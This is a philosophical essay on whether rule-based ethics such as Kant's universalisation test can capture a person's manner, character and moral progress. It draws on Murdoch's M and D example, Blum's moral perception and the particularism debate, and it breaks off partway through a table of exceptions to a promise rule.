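# Rule-Based Ethics, the Perception of Character, and Machine Ethics

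## What a rule evaluates and what it is to perceive a person's character

Rule-based ethics is the family of moral theories that use general rules to judge what people do. The best known is that of the German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804), who held that a person may act on a principle only if she could will it as a law for everyone. Critics say that anyone who judges people this way misses much about them, including how they go about things, what they are like as a whole, and whether they are becoming better people. The dispute also extends to machines. A rule-based system, whether a moral theory or a computer program, reaches its verdicts by applying explicit general rules to cases that someone has already described, and much of the dispute is about how much such a description can capture.

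### Two apologies

Ruth and Colin work for the same printing firm. In the same month, each sends a client's order to the wrong address, and each client loses a week. Both apologise in the same words: "Sorry, I sent it to the wrong place. I should have checked." They also act on the same principle, which is to apologise when their mistake has harmed someone, so as to own up to it. Ruth then asks how the delay affected the client and waits for the answer. Colin recites his apology while checking his phone. Ruth had spent years blaming colleagues for her own mistakes.

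Many people would find a moral difference here, and one part of it is manner, or how a person does an act, whether grudgingly or with care. Colin's manner is offhand. In *Manners of Action*, Robert Audi (2023) argues that ethics has concentrated on deeds, virtues and motives and neglected manner, which he thinks can itself be right or wrong.

Presence is wider, because it is what a person is like as a whole, as shown in speech, silence, attention and bearing. Ruth's presence includes her waiting as much as her question. Other people think they glimpse someone's character through her presence. Her character is her lasting pattern of valuing, noticing, feeling and choosing.

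Ruth's past also bears on whether she has made moral progress, which here means one person's change for the better over time, not a society's. Such progress is a relation between what Ruth was and what she is, so nobody could find it in today's apology alone. Audi (2023), in the *Introduction* to the same book, treats past actions as evidence of what kind of person someone is. This seems right, but the same evidence can support opposite conclusions. A client who knew Ruth's history might take her question as a sign that she has changed, or as her latest way of getting out of trouble, which she has always known how to do. Nothing in the example implies that Colin has such a history.

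### The lying promise

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, stated as what they will do, in what circumstances and for what end. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant distinguishes it from a law, which is a principle everyone ought to act on. To apply his universalisation test, a person asks whether they could will their maxim as a law for everyone.

Kant applies the test to a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. The test evaluates his maxim, which is to get out of financial difficulty by borrowing money and promising to repay it, though he knows he never will. He imagines this maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who thinks himself in need makes such promises. In that world lenders would laugh at a promise to repay, and the promise would no longer get him the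 money, which was its purpose. His maxim therefore destroys itself once everyone has it, and the test's verdict is that he may not act on it.

The liar's fault is that he wants promising to go on working for other people while he makes an exception for himself. He would be at fault even if he ran no risk of discovery. Kant grants that a lie can benefit the liar, and he treats worries about losing people's trust as a matter of prudence. Other maxims fail in a different way. A prosperous man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world in which everybody does the same, but he cannot will it, because some day he will need help himself.

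Ruth and Colin's maxim passes Kant's test, because apologies would still work if everyone who had cost another person something apologised in order to own up to it. Ruth and Colin must get the same verdict because they share a maxim, which includes neither Colin's phone nor Ruth's past. Any procedure that works consistently from a description, not only Kant's, will give the same verdict on two people who fit that description.

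Two points complicate the critics' case. First, Kant is concerned with more than whether an action is permitted. He also locates its moral worth in the maxim behind it, and he thinks nobody can observe that maxim with certainty, not even the person acting on it. On his view, the client who watches Colin has at best weak evidence about what matters most. Second, the universalisation test is only part of Kant's ethics. Allen Wood remarks in a note to his translation of Kant that only one ethical duty in the later *Metaphysics of Morals*, the duty to help others, rests on anything like this test, while the other fifteen rest on the formula of treating humanity always as an end and never merely as a means.

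That formula may make the manner of an act relevant in another way. Kenneth Walden gives the example of a bus driver in *Means, Ends, and Persons*, a review of Audi's 2016 book of the same name. A passenger may use the driver solely as a means of getting to work. She uses him *merely* as a means only if she has no concern for him beyond that, so that she would feel no inclination to help if he clutched his chest and gasped. Audi argues that drawing this distinction requires looking at the person's reasons and at how she acts, such as cruelly or generously, as well as at the act itself.

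### What "moral perception" can mean

Moral perception is noticing what matters morally in a situation or a person, without working it out from premises. Philosophers use the phrase for at least three abilities, and evidence that people have one is not evidence that they have the others.

Some use "moral perception" to mean seeing that an act is wrong. Peter Shiu-Hwa Tsu (2020), in *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, imagines a witness hiding in a room while one man repeatedly stabs another, who begs him to stop. The witness plainly sees a killing, but it is harder to say whether she sees its *wrongness*, since wrongness has no size, colour or smell. Audi (2023), in *Moral Perception and Singular Moral Judgment*, answers that people perceive moral properties by responding to their grounds, such as the violence of a slap. Doubters reply that wrongness has no distinctive look,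 and that perception is a causal process whereas wrongness does not seem to cause anything.

The phrase can also mean noticing which features of a situation matter. The standard example is Lawrence Blum's, and Vance and Werner (2022) build on it in *Attentional Moral Perception*. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman stands near them with two full shopping bags. John is aware of her, but Joan is aware that the woman is uncomfortable. Joan notices this without perceiving a property called wrongness. Vance and Werner claim that the attention of people like Joan tends to go to whatever makes a moral difference, and that a change in where attention goes can change what people judge and decide. The things that make the difference are usually ordinary in themselves, such as a wince, or a red traffic light when a car has just hit a pedestrian. On most other occasions, a red light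 has no moral significance.

Vance and Werner think this modest ability explains most of what philosophers have wanted from moral perception: why Joan notices the woman, how she recognises a moral situation before applying any theory, and why she makes fewer mistakes than John would about who is suffering. In *Moral perception and particularity* (1994), Blum counts whether people see or miss such features among the most important moral differences between them.

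Seeing what a person is like is different again. *Moral Perception as Imaginative Apprehension* objects that philosophers usually reduce moral perception to registering moral properties. It draws on Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher who placed a just and loving attention to individuals at the centre of moral life, and describes an imaginative exploration of particular persons, situations and events. This exploration is not limited to persons, and it overlaps with what Joan does on the train. But when its object is a person, it clearly involves more than picking out a feature.

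Colin's apology shows that someone can exercise one of these abilities without the others. The client sees no obviously wrong act. If she is as perceptive as Joan, she notices the phone, a feature that matters, but she may still misjudge Colin. His daughter might be in surgery that afternoon, in which case the phone is no sign of indifference to anyone. An old friend might know very well that Colin is careless of other people and yet not notice the phone today.

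### Whether rules can supply it

"Rules cannot capture this" is a common complaint, and it runs together three claims that need separate arguments.

The claim may be about where the perception comes from. Suppose Colin learns a rule that he must attend to how his mistakes harm other people. Will he begin to notice the harm? Tsu distinguishes the possibility that having the right rules is enough for moral perception from the possibility that it is only necessary. Someone seriously committed to a rule can still fail, after a long day's work, to notice what the rule makes important. This counts against the idea that rules are enough, but it leaves open whether they are necessary.

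The claim that people who live by rules lack this perception is much harder to believe. A nurse who follows a dosage chart exactly can also see that her patient is frightened. Kant expects something of the kind, since he says that moral laws require a power of judgment sharpened by experience, partly to tell which cases they apply to. If rules do not produce this power, the rule-follower may have got it from her upbringing or from having been frightened herself.

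Finally, the complaint may mean that what the perceptive person sees is not codifiable, that is, nobody could write it down as rules that someone without moral sensitivity could apply correctly. Children speak grammatically before they read a grammar book, and a grammar book could be complete without making anyone fluent. Similarly, someone might be able to write a full account of what Ruth notices even if Ruth never used one and Colin could not learn to see by reading it.

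These distinctions matter because an argument for one of the claims is often mistaken for an argument for another. Particularists, who hold that moral judgement does not depend on general principles, say that a perfect judge would need far more than a stock of principles and the ability to apply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* includes this claim in the strongest defensible version of their view. A defender of rules can agree with it. According to the same entry, even people who see moral judgement as the application of principles need not think it is mechanical, since it takes judgement to tell whether a principle applies and what it requires. So the two sides nearly agree that rules are not enough. They disagree about whether judgement needs rules at all, and whether anyone could write down what else it needs.

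### What a defender of rules can say

A defender of rules might deny that Ruth and Colin act on the same maxim. She might say that Colin's real maxim is to say the words of an apology so that the matter closes with the least trouble to himself. That maxim looks much like the lying promise when universalised, because apologies would soon stop settling matters if everyone apologised this way. Kant's own theory offers support for this reply. Sabina Vaccarino Bremner finds in his account of reflective judgement a capacity for picking out the particulars that matter and forming them into maxims, and she thinks that awkward particulars can sometimes lead a person to revise her principles.

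Enriching the maxim may not capture the difference, though, because Colin may sincerely want to own up and simply be bad at attending to people. The maxims would then be the same. And an observer who does rewrite Colin's maxim relies on what she saw in his manner, so her perception comes before the test.

Another reply is to leave the maxim alone and add rules about manner, such as putting the phone away, asking what harm the mistake did and waiting for the answer. Ruth's question is a further act and not just a way of apologising, so a rule could require it. Audi's view partly supports this reply, because he thinks that people can intend the manner of an act as well as the act, and a rule can presumably demand whatever people can intend. But Audi (2021), in *Acting rightly*, also argues that manners of acting apparently do not reduce to kinds of action. If he is right, a longer list of required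 acts will always leave something out, since Colin can put his phone in a drawer, ask the question, wait for the answer and do all of it grudgingly. A critic of Audi can answer that apologising grudgingly is a more specific kind of act than apologising, and that a rule may forbid it like any other act, but someone would still have to recognise grudgingness to apply that rule.

The defender can also deny that the difference matters morally. Each client was owed an apology and each got one. Ruth may be better company, but that may be a matter of warmth or social ease, and it is not obvious that either deserves moral credit. This reply has some force, because attractive qualities can serve bad ends. Kant observes that a villain's coolness makes him both more dangerous and more abominable, and a swindler might well have apologised more beautifully than Ruth did. On a weaker version of the reply,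 manner affects how much credit a person deserves but not whether she did what she owed. Colin's client could reasonably reject even that, on the grounds that a man who reads his messages while he says sorry has not yet apologised to her.

All of the replies deal with Colin's phone more easily than with Ruth's past. Her old habit of blaming colleagues is not part of today's maxim, however much detail anyone adds to it, and it is not a manner of apologising. A defender of rules could add a duty to improve oneself and then ask whether Ruth has been trying. The answer would not settle whether she has become a different sort of person, which her colleagues can probably judge better than the client can.

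## Murdoch and Blum: moral life depends on how we see people

Colleagues who wanted to know whether Ruth had changed would look at whether she now admits her mistakes, but also at how she talks about the people she used to blame and whether she still finds their blunders funny. Iris Murdoch thought moral philosophers had lost sight of the second kind of evidence. She argued this in "Vision and Choice in Morality", a paper she gave at a philosophy conference in Aberystwyth in 1956.

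### What people take in when they assess someone

Murdoch says in that paper that when we assess other people, we consider their "total vision of life" as well as how they solve practical problems. This vision shows in how they talk and when they keep quiet, how they judge others and see their own lives, and what they admire or laugh at. Widdows (2023) takes the point to be that a person's choices make sense only against this background, which connects them and helps explain why this particular person made them.

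Katsafanas (2024), in *Depth, Articulacy, and the Ego*, gives the example of Alfred, who tells a joke that relies on racial stereotypes. Beatrice finds him repulsive. Clarice finds him charming and thinks he is being playful about political correctness. Neither woman has yet decided to do anything, and they might even agree on every principle about how to treat people of other races, but anyone watching has already learned something about both from their reactions.

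The philosophers Murdoch argued against gave little importance to how we see people. R. M. Hare, whose theory was very influential in Oxford at the time, held that moral judgements are prescriptions, or instructions about what to do. On his view, a prescription is moral if the speaker prescribes it for everyone in relevantly similar circumstances. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, moral philosophers of the period widely assumed that everyone lives in the same world of facts and brings values to it. They also assumed that a person's stream of consciousness matters little, because we can characterise her morally only by her overt acts.

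The other speaker in Aberystwyth, R. W. Hepburn, had argued that trying to give one's life a meaningful pattern is a moral activity, even when the pattern is too personal to be a principle for everyone. Gomes, in *Iris Murdoch*, describes how Murdoch sided with Hepburn but objected that he still treated understanding and reflection as preliminaries to choice. She thought that sometimes restating the facts doesn't help, and a person needs to see the situation afresh.

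This is also why she denies that universal rules describe all of moral life. She grants that many people live by rules that they think everyone should follow and that they could defend to anyone. But others see morality as the exploration of a mystery as it concerns each of them, and they are wary of thinking they have ever fully understood another person. A woman might believe that looking after her difficult brother is her task in life, though she does not yet understand what the task involves. Hare can ask whether she would prescribe the same for anybody exactly like her with a brother exactly like hers. She can say yes, but the resulting rule fits one person and does not help her work out what to do for him. Murdoch objects that philosophers can make the universal formula cover such people only by making it extremely abstract. She thinks the rule-based picture fits one part of moral life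 and misleads when philosophers present it as neutral or complete, but *Iris Murdoch and the Varieties of Virtue Ethics* (Banicki, 2015) stresses that she does not call it false.

This is a good argument against anyone who claims to have described what all moral thinking has in common. It is weaker against someone who uses the universalisation test to say how people *ought* to think, since he can reply that the woman with the brother is mistaken about morality. To answer him, Murdoch needed a case in which someone plainly does something good that an ethics of choices has no place for. She offered one in *The Idea of Perfection* (Yale Review, 1964).

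### The agent as a choosing will

Murdoch's stated target in that essay is Stuart Hampshire, a philosopher she admired. She thought his book *Thought and Action* (1959) spelled out a picture of the person that others took for granted. On this picture, to act is to bring about a recognisable change in the world. Whatever is real is open to several observers, so thoughts that never lead to speech or action are like shadows. The will does not control beliefs, because reasoning produces them by its own rules. Only the will, which surveys the facts and chooses, is left as the person's own. Murdoch compares this to visiting a shop, where the customer inspects the goods objectively and then picks something.

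The picture rests on an argument about how words for mental states get their meaning. A child learns the word "decision" by watching people who say "I have decided" and then act, not by looking inward and finding a special kind of event. If a man announces a decision but never acts on it, however good his opportunities, other people will conclude that he had not really decided. On this argument, nothing inward is essential to deciding. Murdoch traces the argument to Wittgenstein and considers it sound in some cases, such as the word "red", where what matters is whether a driver stops at the traffic light, not what colours he pictures. But she thinks that Hampshire and others drew conclusions about morality from it that Wittgenstein never drew, in particular that the inner life is not a moral matter.

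Murdoch calls the resulting figure a marriage of Kantian liberalism with Wittgenstein's logic. The Kantian part is the free individual who stands alone and chooses for reasons anyone could examine. Her imagined opponent objects, quoting Kant, that the command to love our neighbour concerns what we do for him, not what we feel.

### M and D

M is a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law, D, good-hearted but unpolished, too familiar, sometimes rude and always juvenile. She also dislikes D's accent and clothes. But M is a very correct person, so she behaves beautifully to D and never lets her opinion show. Murdoch then supposes that the couple have emigrated or that D has died, so that whatever happens next happens entirely in M's mind.

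M tells herself that she is old-fashioned, perhaps snobbish and certainly jealous, and she decides to look again rather than hold on to her grievance. Although M's outward behaviour does not change, she gradually comes to see D as refreshingly simple rather than vulgar, and as spontaneous rather than undignified.

A follower of Hampshire will ask what M has done. If her reflections had led her to treat D better, they could count as part of that later conduct, but they led to no such conduct. He may suggest that "M's view of D has changed" means only that M, if she spoke her mind, would now say different things from what she would have said three years ago. Murdoch replies that this could be true even if nothing had gone on in M's mind in the meantime, since people sometimes just find that they have a new opinion. But M has been mentally active. She may, for example, have been tempted to enjoy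 a private caricature of D and had to resist it, a kind of struggle familiar to readers of novels.

Murdoch calls this *moral* activity because M is trying to meet a standard. She wants to see D justly and lovingly as well as accurately, and she can do that better or worse, so she can make progress. She will never finish, partly because there is always more to understand about another person, and partly because her grasp of words like "spontaneous" deepens as she uses them. Most readers will agree that M deserves some credit, and anyone who does has given up the view that only public acts matter morally. The example is also a problem for a theory that evaluates only M's maxim for dealing with D, because that maxim, roughly to be courteous to her son's wife whatever she thinks of her, stays the same while her view of D changes.

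M's own moral progress and the accuracy of her view of D both matter, and one could occur without the other. M might become less jealous and snobbish and still misjudge D. Or she might come to see D accurately without any moral effort, because a fashionable friend happened to praise D's manners.

Nobody else can see what M has achieved, because her perfect manners conceal her vision throughout. In the 1956 paper, by contrast, a person's vision shows in her talk and her jokes. The example therefore supports the claim that inner change matters morally, but not the claim that other people can perceive it. In real life, M's contempt would probably have shown in her manner, and D would have felt it. Murdoch has to exclude this to keep the change wholly inward.

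### Attention

Murdoch calls what M does "attention", a word she borrows from the French philosopher Simone Weil to mean "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She reserves it for this good kind of looking and suggests "looking" as the neutral term, because people also put a great deal of energy into false pictures that are convincingly coherent. M's first picture of D, with its matching set of insults, was one of these.

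The main obstacle is the self. As Gomes explains, Murdoch traces failures of vision to a "fat relentless ego" and its consoling fantasies, which she thinks can stop someone from seeing a blade of grass or another person. To attend to D, M has to set aside her jealousy and her hopes for her son for a while, which Murdoch calls "unselfing".

Attention also shapes choice. People can choose only within the world they see, and their habits of looking build up that world over years, so most of the choosing is done by the time they face a decision. Suppose D had stayed nearby and fallen ill. The earlier M would have had to make herself go and help, whereas the later M might have gone without having to push herself. Murdoch says that someone who attended properly would have no choices left to make, and she regards this as the ideal. People therefore cannot suddenly make themselves better by an act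 of will, though they have slight control over where they look.

Carpenter (2025), in *‘It is perfectly obvious that goodness is connected with knowledge’*, reads Murdoch as holding that morality consists in transforming one's consciousness by coming to know reality. Carpenter thinks this distinguishes Murdoch's view from action-centred theories and from Aristotelian virtue ethics.

Murdoch does not think life is always like this. She says that when people pay their bills, they are just "anybody", doing what is proper for ordinary public reasons. She also insists that overt actions matter in themselves. Someone may even decide to act by rule, without a supporting insight, and find that the insight comes afterwards. So rules have a place in her account of how people improve, and critics of rule-based ethics who borrow from her could easily miss this.

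It is less clear whether attention is a kind of *moral* perception. Gomes notes that "moral vision" could mean vision of moral things, as colour vision is vision of colours, or vision that is itself a moral achievement. He finds something of both in Murdoch but thinks each can mislead. The words M needs to see D properly, such as "spontaneous", are ordinary ones, and seeing anything accurately can take the same effort. On his reading, Murdoch describes a loving gaze at the reality of other people rather than a special moral vision.

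### Blum on what comes before judgement

Lawrence Blum makes a more modest case that does not depend on love. In *Moral perception and particularity* he points out that moral theories tend to begin with someone who already knows that she faces a moral problem and has to decide what to do. She then uses judgement to work out which principle applies and what it requires. But she has to perceive the situation first, and if she perceives it badly, she can go wrong even if her principles are excellent and she reasons well from them.

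In one of Blum's examples, an administrator named Theresa has a subordinate, Julio, with a painful, disabling leg condition. He asks her to help work out how the department can accommodate it. Theresa knows that the company has a duty to do this, but she cannot grasp how much pain Julio is in or how it affects his work. She offers him less than he needs and makes him feel that she finds him self-pitying. Another manager who accepted the same duty might have understood within minutes, perhaps from the way he lowered himself into a chair. Blum's two subway passengers can differ in the same way, since John could accept every principle about helping strangers that Joan accepts.

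A defender of rules can rightly point out that Theresa broke one, which is an important difference from M's case. Julio can appeal to the company's duty, and a tribunal could enforce it without anyone looking at him lovingly. But Theresa applied the rule to Julio's condition as she saw it, so the rule did not help her recognize that her offer fell short. A further rule to take other people's pain seriously might not have helped either, since she may well believe she already does.

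Kant's requirement that judgment be sharpened by experience does not fully answer Blum either. Such judgment helps a person tell which rule fits a case, but Theresa's problem is how she sees the case in the first place. A Kantian could extend judgment to include noticing, and the disagreement would then be partly about words. The Kantian would still have to explain how anyone acquires this broader ability.

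Blum does not think that we notice everything through a single faculty, so Theresa may be quick to see other kinds of distress. This makes his view easier to accept than Murdoch's. It also leaves open whether the more perceptive manager may have once learned a rule that trained her to look for pain.

### Clearer sight or kinder illusion

Theresa is clearly mistaken, because Julio's leg hurts whatever she thinks about it. It is much harder to show that M now sees D more clearly. Murdoch admits that some people might say of M that "she deludes herself", and that one of M's motives might be reluctance to think of her son as unfortunate. She replies only that she is imagining a case in which love or justice moved M. Murdoch can stipulate this because she invented the example, but M cannot settle her own motives that way. M has two ways of describing the same behaviour, and the second is more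 comfortable to live with. She also cannot check her new view against D's behaviour, because Murdoch removed D from the example to show that the change was in M alone.

The language of vision can hide the difficulty. As Gomes notes, Blum distinguishes talk of perception that implies things are as the perceiver takes them to be from talk that does not. M knows that she now takes D to be different, but the question is whether D is as M now takes her to be. Murdoch says that M sees D as she really is when M is just and loving. But M then needs to know whether she is being just and loving, and feeling sure of it is not enough, since a doting parent would feel sure that he saw his child justly and lovingly even if the child were dreadful.

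Murdoch's defenders can reply that loving someone, in her sense, does not mean judging them leniently. Clarke, in *Iris Murdoch*, explains that Murdoch identifies goodness with seeing people undistorted by how one fears, expects or would like them to be. Wishes distort as much as fears do, so M should be as suspicious of her hope that her son married well as she was of her jealousy. Murdoch also says that people especially need to see justly when they have to perceive suffering or wickedness, so looking at someone lovingly could reveal that they are cruel. This gives M a way to check her new picture of D, which would be more credible if it included a few things she would rather not have found.

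Mason, in *Reconceiving Murdochian Realism*, has a more radical interpretation. She argues that Murdoch's realism is not the standard kind, because for Murdoch truth and reality are themselves ethical concepts. To be realistic about D is to do her justice, and nobody can explain what that means in ethically neutral terms. If so, a critic who wants proof that M's view is accurate before he will call it just wants something impossible. This seems a faithful reading of Murdoch, but it may leave M and someone who thinks her deluded with no neutral way to settle their disagreement. Murdoch concedes that her theory is circular, though she says the same of its rival.

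M can still check her view of D in ordinary ways. Murdoch suggests that M might get help from someone who knew D and whose way of thinking M could follow, since people often learn to see by talking about something they can both look at. D's sister, for instance, could tell M whether D was equally blunt with her own friends, and whether she stopped when it hurt them. If D was blunt only with people who could do nothing for her, "spontaneous" is the wrong word. The sister could show that M was fooling herself, but she could not confirm that M had understood D fully, which on Murdoch's view nobody ever does.

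These checks fail if everyone M consults shares her blind spots. "Vulgar" is a class word, and the women M has tea with might readily confirm her judgment. Clarke reports that critics, including Blum and Martha Nussbaum, accuse Murdoch of paying too little attention to how social and political conditions shape what people see. Clarke also reports Sabina Lovibond's charge that Murdoch equates virtue with self-abnegation and so lends support to reactionary gender politics.

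The danger Lovibond has in mind is hard to see in M's story because M is the one who looks down on D. Suppose D had noticed the contempt and told herself to look again. By setting her own feelings aside and searching for a kinder word, she might have talked herself into excusing it. Other scholars have defended Murdoch against Lovibond. Clarke thinks Murdoch's concept of the individual fits the Enlightenment ideal of a society in which people live together as free equals. On that reading, D could say that she is an individual too, and that a just view of the situation has to include how M treats her. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on a principle of equality to determine when loving attention has gone wrong, which a defender of rules could cite as support.

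### Does the example refute Kant?

M is a counterexample to the view that morality concerns only public acts. Kant did not hold that view, since he located an action's moral worth in its maxim. Murdoch is fairly gentle with him in *The Idea of Perfection*. She denies that he belongs with the existentialists who claim him, because reason for Kant is an ideal that people approach without ever reaching, much as M approaches a just view of D. She mentions his remark in the *Groundwork* that people must judge even Christ by their own reason. Kant was worried about blind obedience to a person, while Murdoch is more worried that someone who looks for the ideal inside himself will see only himself. She allows, though, that the choice between Christ and reason is partly a matter of tactics and temperament.

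A Kantian can also find a maxim for what M does. When she decides to look again, she might be acting on the principle of re-examining her harsh judgements whenever she has a motive for making them, so as to be fair to the people she judges. Everyone could adopt this principle, so a Kantian can require M's effort. Some of Kant's readers go further and treat respect for persons as a form of attention. Neither the maxim nor Murdoch's account specifies what M will find or when she has looked for long enough.

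Murdoch's complaint about history is harder for a Kantian to accommodate. She says that Kant and Hume both abhor history, and with it the idea that a person's past can affect what a moral concept means to her. Repentance may mean different things to someone at different times in her life, and nobody can fully understand what it means to her apart from that life. If Murdoch is right, Ruth's "I should have checked", after years of blaming other people, means something that the same words from Colin do not. A principle addressed to everyone leaves out this difference. A Kantian might accept this and say that the principle was only meant to settle what Ruth owes the client. To say anything about how much she has improved, he would have to explain how a person's principles can get better over time.

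## Particularism: why moral perception may not reduce to rules

Theresa's company could try to stop other managers from repeating her mistake by writing more guidance. It could tell them to ask how long an employee can stand, to watch how he gets out of a chair, and to remember that people play down pain in front of a boss. This guidance would have helped Julio, but it would help less with someone who exaggerates, or who finds questions about his body humiliating, so the company would need to add advice about them too. Particularists doubt that anyone could finish the list. Their two main arguments come from Jonathan Dancy and John McDowell.

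### Dancy: one feature can count both ways

Dancy attacks two kinds of moral principle, absolute and contributory. Under an absolute principle about promises, breaking one is always wrong, whatever the reasons for doing so. Under a contributory principle, breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other facts may outweigh it. Dancy thinks absolute principles leave no room for real moral conflict. If keeping a promise were always right and cruelty always wrong, a man who kept a promise to do something cruel would act both rightly and wrongly, so one of the principles would have to be abandoned. Contributory principles avoid this problem. The Oxford philosopher W. D. Ross based his ethics on them in 1930, with principles about promises, gratitude, harm and a few other matters, and many generalists still follow him.

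Dancy's case against contributory principles rests on what he calls the holism of reasons: a fact that is a reason for something in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. His argument, which he sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, runs roughly as follows:

1. Reasons for belief are holistic. If a cup looks red to someone, that is normally a reason for her to think it is red. If she believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to think the cup is blue.
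2. Moral reasons work in the same way as other reasons.
3. So moral reasons are holistic.
4. A contributory principle is true only if the feature it names counts the same way in every case.
5. So moral thought does not depend on a supply of true contributory principles.

Dancy argues that once she believes she has taken the drug, the cup's red appearance is no reason at all to think it is red, rather than a weak reason that the drug outweighs. He thinks facts about actions work similarly. The fact that an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but can be a reason for it when someone is protesting against a law that interferes in private life. In another of his examples, the pleasure a crowd takes in a hanging makes the hanging worse.

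He also thinks that principles do harm in practice. He objects to "looking away", the habit of deciding one case by making it fit an earlier one. Theresa might look away from Julio if she refused him more help because she had refused a colleague with a bad back the year before. Benedict Smith (2006) discusses this objection in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement*.

Experience can still help a particularist. Dancy compares an experienced judge's understanding of cruelty with an English speaker's understanding of "and". The word usually joins two claims, but it does something else in "two and two make four", and something different again when a parent finds a child downstairs at midnight and says, "And what do you think you are doing?" Speakers understand these uses without tracing them to a central one. Similarly, someone who knows many of the differences that cruelty can make is prepared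 to recognize a new one.

Brad Hooker (1999), in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad*, doubts both premises about reasons. He suspects that the full reason for thinking the cup is red includes a belief that conditions are normal. If so, the woman who thinks she has taken the drug never had the full reason, because she lacks that belief, and no reason has switched from supporting a conclusion to opposing it. Hooker also thinks reasons for action differ from reasons for belief. Someone who rightly breaks a promise because of an emergency still owes an apology, so the promise kept some force, whereas a misleading appearance may keep none. This is true of promises outweighed by something more urgent, but Dancy's examples concern reasons that disappear, and Hooker agrees that a promise obtained by fraud has no force.

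A bigger problem for Dancy's argument is that holism is compatible with rules. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge explain why in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016). Kant arguably thinks that the happiness an act would bring is a reason to do it only if the happiness and the way of getting it are both morally permissible. Happiness then varies in relevance just as Dancy describes, yet one rule covers all the variation. Dancy replies that any such rule would be a "cosmic accident". McKeever and Ridge answer that this depends on what goodness is. If being good were being a pleasure without malice, it would be no accident that malicious pleasures are never good.

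The generalists have the stronger argument here. Holism makes it likely that a rule without conditions will fail in some case, but Dancy needs a further reason to think that nobody could ever state all the conditions.

### McDowell: no common shape

McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, may provide that reason. He begins with what a kind person knows. Her kindness is not a blind habit or instinct, like the so-called courage of a lioness defending her cubs, because she acts as she does for a reason, namely that the situation requires it. She must therefore be aware of that requirement each time. McDowell calls this a reliable sensitivity and counts what it tells her as knowledge. In another essay, which Tsu quotes, he adds that however many things we list to which a moral word applies, there may be no way of grouping just those things together in non-moral terms. Philosophers call this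 idea shapelessness. Together the two thoughts give an argument:

1. A kind person reliably knows what kindness requires in one situation after another.
2. The situations that require kindness have nothing in common that anyone could state without using moral terms.
3. Someone without moral sensitivity could apply a rule about kindness correctly only if it picked out those situations in non-moral terms.
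4. So no list of rules that such a person could apply captures what the kind person knows.

McDowell's idea of shapelessness is that there may be no way to describe these situations in non-moral terms that is shorter than listing them all. Nearly everyone in the debate accepts that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so someone with unlimited time could list every possible situation in non-moral terms and write the right verdict beside each. Neither side would call this list a principle, because it would be enormous and full of irrelevant detail, and would explain nothing.

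McDowell agrees that reason requires consistency, but he denies that acting consistently requires following a universal principle that someone could formulate. He regards as a prejudice about rationality the objection that a kind person cannot be consistent without a rule, since nothing else would make her kindness today the same sort of thing as her kindness yesterday. A Kantian may still think that her reasons are incomplete until pure practical reason supports them. *Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst 2022) defends McDowell against this Kantian objection and concludes that ordinary moral reasons do not need that support.

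The premise about shapelessness is the weak point. McDowell says only that there *may* be no common shape, which implies only that kindness may not be codifiable. Tsu tries to show more, arguing that the pain of a needle need not matter morally when a nurse is drawing blood, and that a lie need not matter in a game called Bluffing, whose rules allow it. The needle's pain arguably does matter, since it is a reason for the nurse to be gentle. A generalist could also use these cases to refine the rules, so that they cover only pain the sufferer has not agreed to and lies told outside games of deception. To establish shapelessness, Tsu would have to show that every such refinement fails, and a few examples cannot show that.

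McKeever and Ridge observe that fluent speakers spot bad grammar without consulting its rules, so the fact that kind people see what to do in the same way does not support particularism either.

### Learning to recognise cruelty

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith think moral words must have a shape because people manage to learn them. Suppose a child hears adults call a few dozen acts cruel. Soon she applies the word to acts that nobody has discussed with her, and mostly she gets it right. As Tsu reports their argument, her finite mind could handle the unlimited possible cases only if cruel acts shared some finite pattern that she could learn.

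The philosopher Paul Churchland has a different explanation of how she does it. He draws on connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units that learns from examples. He thinks the child acquires a prototype of cruelty, a cluster of features that typical cases more or less share, and recognises new cases by their resemblance to it. The cluster might consist of a victim who suffers, someone who means them to suffer, enjoyment of their suffering, a victim who cannot get away, and the lack of any good purpose. A case in which a boy torments a trapped cat for fun has all five features. A man who keeps forgetting to feed his dog neither wants it to suffer nor enjoys its suffering, yet many people would call him cruel. Churchland thinks no strict rule could cover every case of cruelty, because some cases lack some of the central features.

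Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that a prototype is a pattern too. If an act is cruel when it has enough of the central features, then all cruel acts have in common that they have "this feature or that feature or that one". Tsu objects that a prototype is a set of features that typical cases have *together*, and an "or" list leaves out that they occur together. Tsu adds that two acts can both satisfy the list although one is a much more typical case of cruelty, a difference that the list does not capture.

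These objections defeat only a crude version of the reply. A rule that counts an act as cruel if it has any three of the five features is short and definite. It covers the man with the dog and explains why the boy, who has all five, is the more typical case. Real prototypes are surely messier, but the child has a finite brain and learned from a finite number of examples, so it seems safe to say that her use of the word has *some* pattern.

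This is less than generalists need. The pattern might be far too complicated for anyone to write down as a rule, let alone use. It is also a pattern in how people apply the word, and they can apply it wrongly. Children in a slave-owning town might learn to use "cruel" exactly as their parents did, and never apply it to what their parents did to slaves. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give a good reason to doubt that what people learn is completely shapeless, but they do not show that what is actually cruel can be codified.

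### How many exceptions a promise needs

McKeever and Ridge argue from practical wisdom, the ability to judge well in a wide range of situations, including new ones. Wise people reliably notice morally relevant features. Their minds are limited, so they could not be so reliable if there were more potentially relevant features than they could keep track of. McKeever and Ridge conclude that these features must form a manageable list, which rules can specify.

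Unlike Ross, McKeever and Ridge accept holism, so their rules have to include the conditions under which a feature stops counting. Tsu tests this on promises by adding exceptions to the rule that keeping a promise counts in favour of an act:

| Exceptions in the rule | A case that still causes trouble |
|---|---|
| None | A robber forces a promise out of his victim |
| Forced promises | Someone forces a violent man to promise not to harm the innocent |
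| Forced promises, unless the force protects the innocent | A man promises to kill his friend's enemy |
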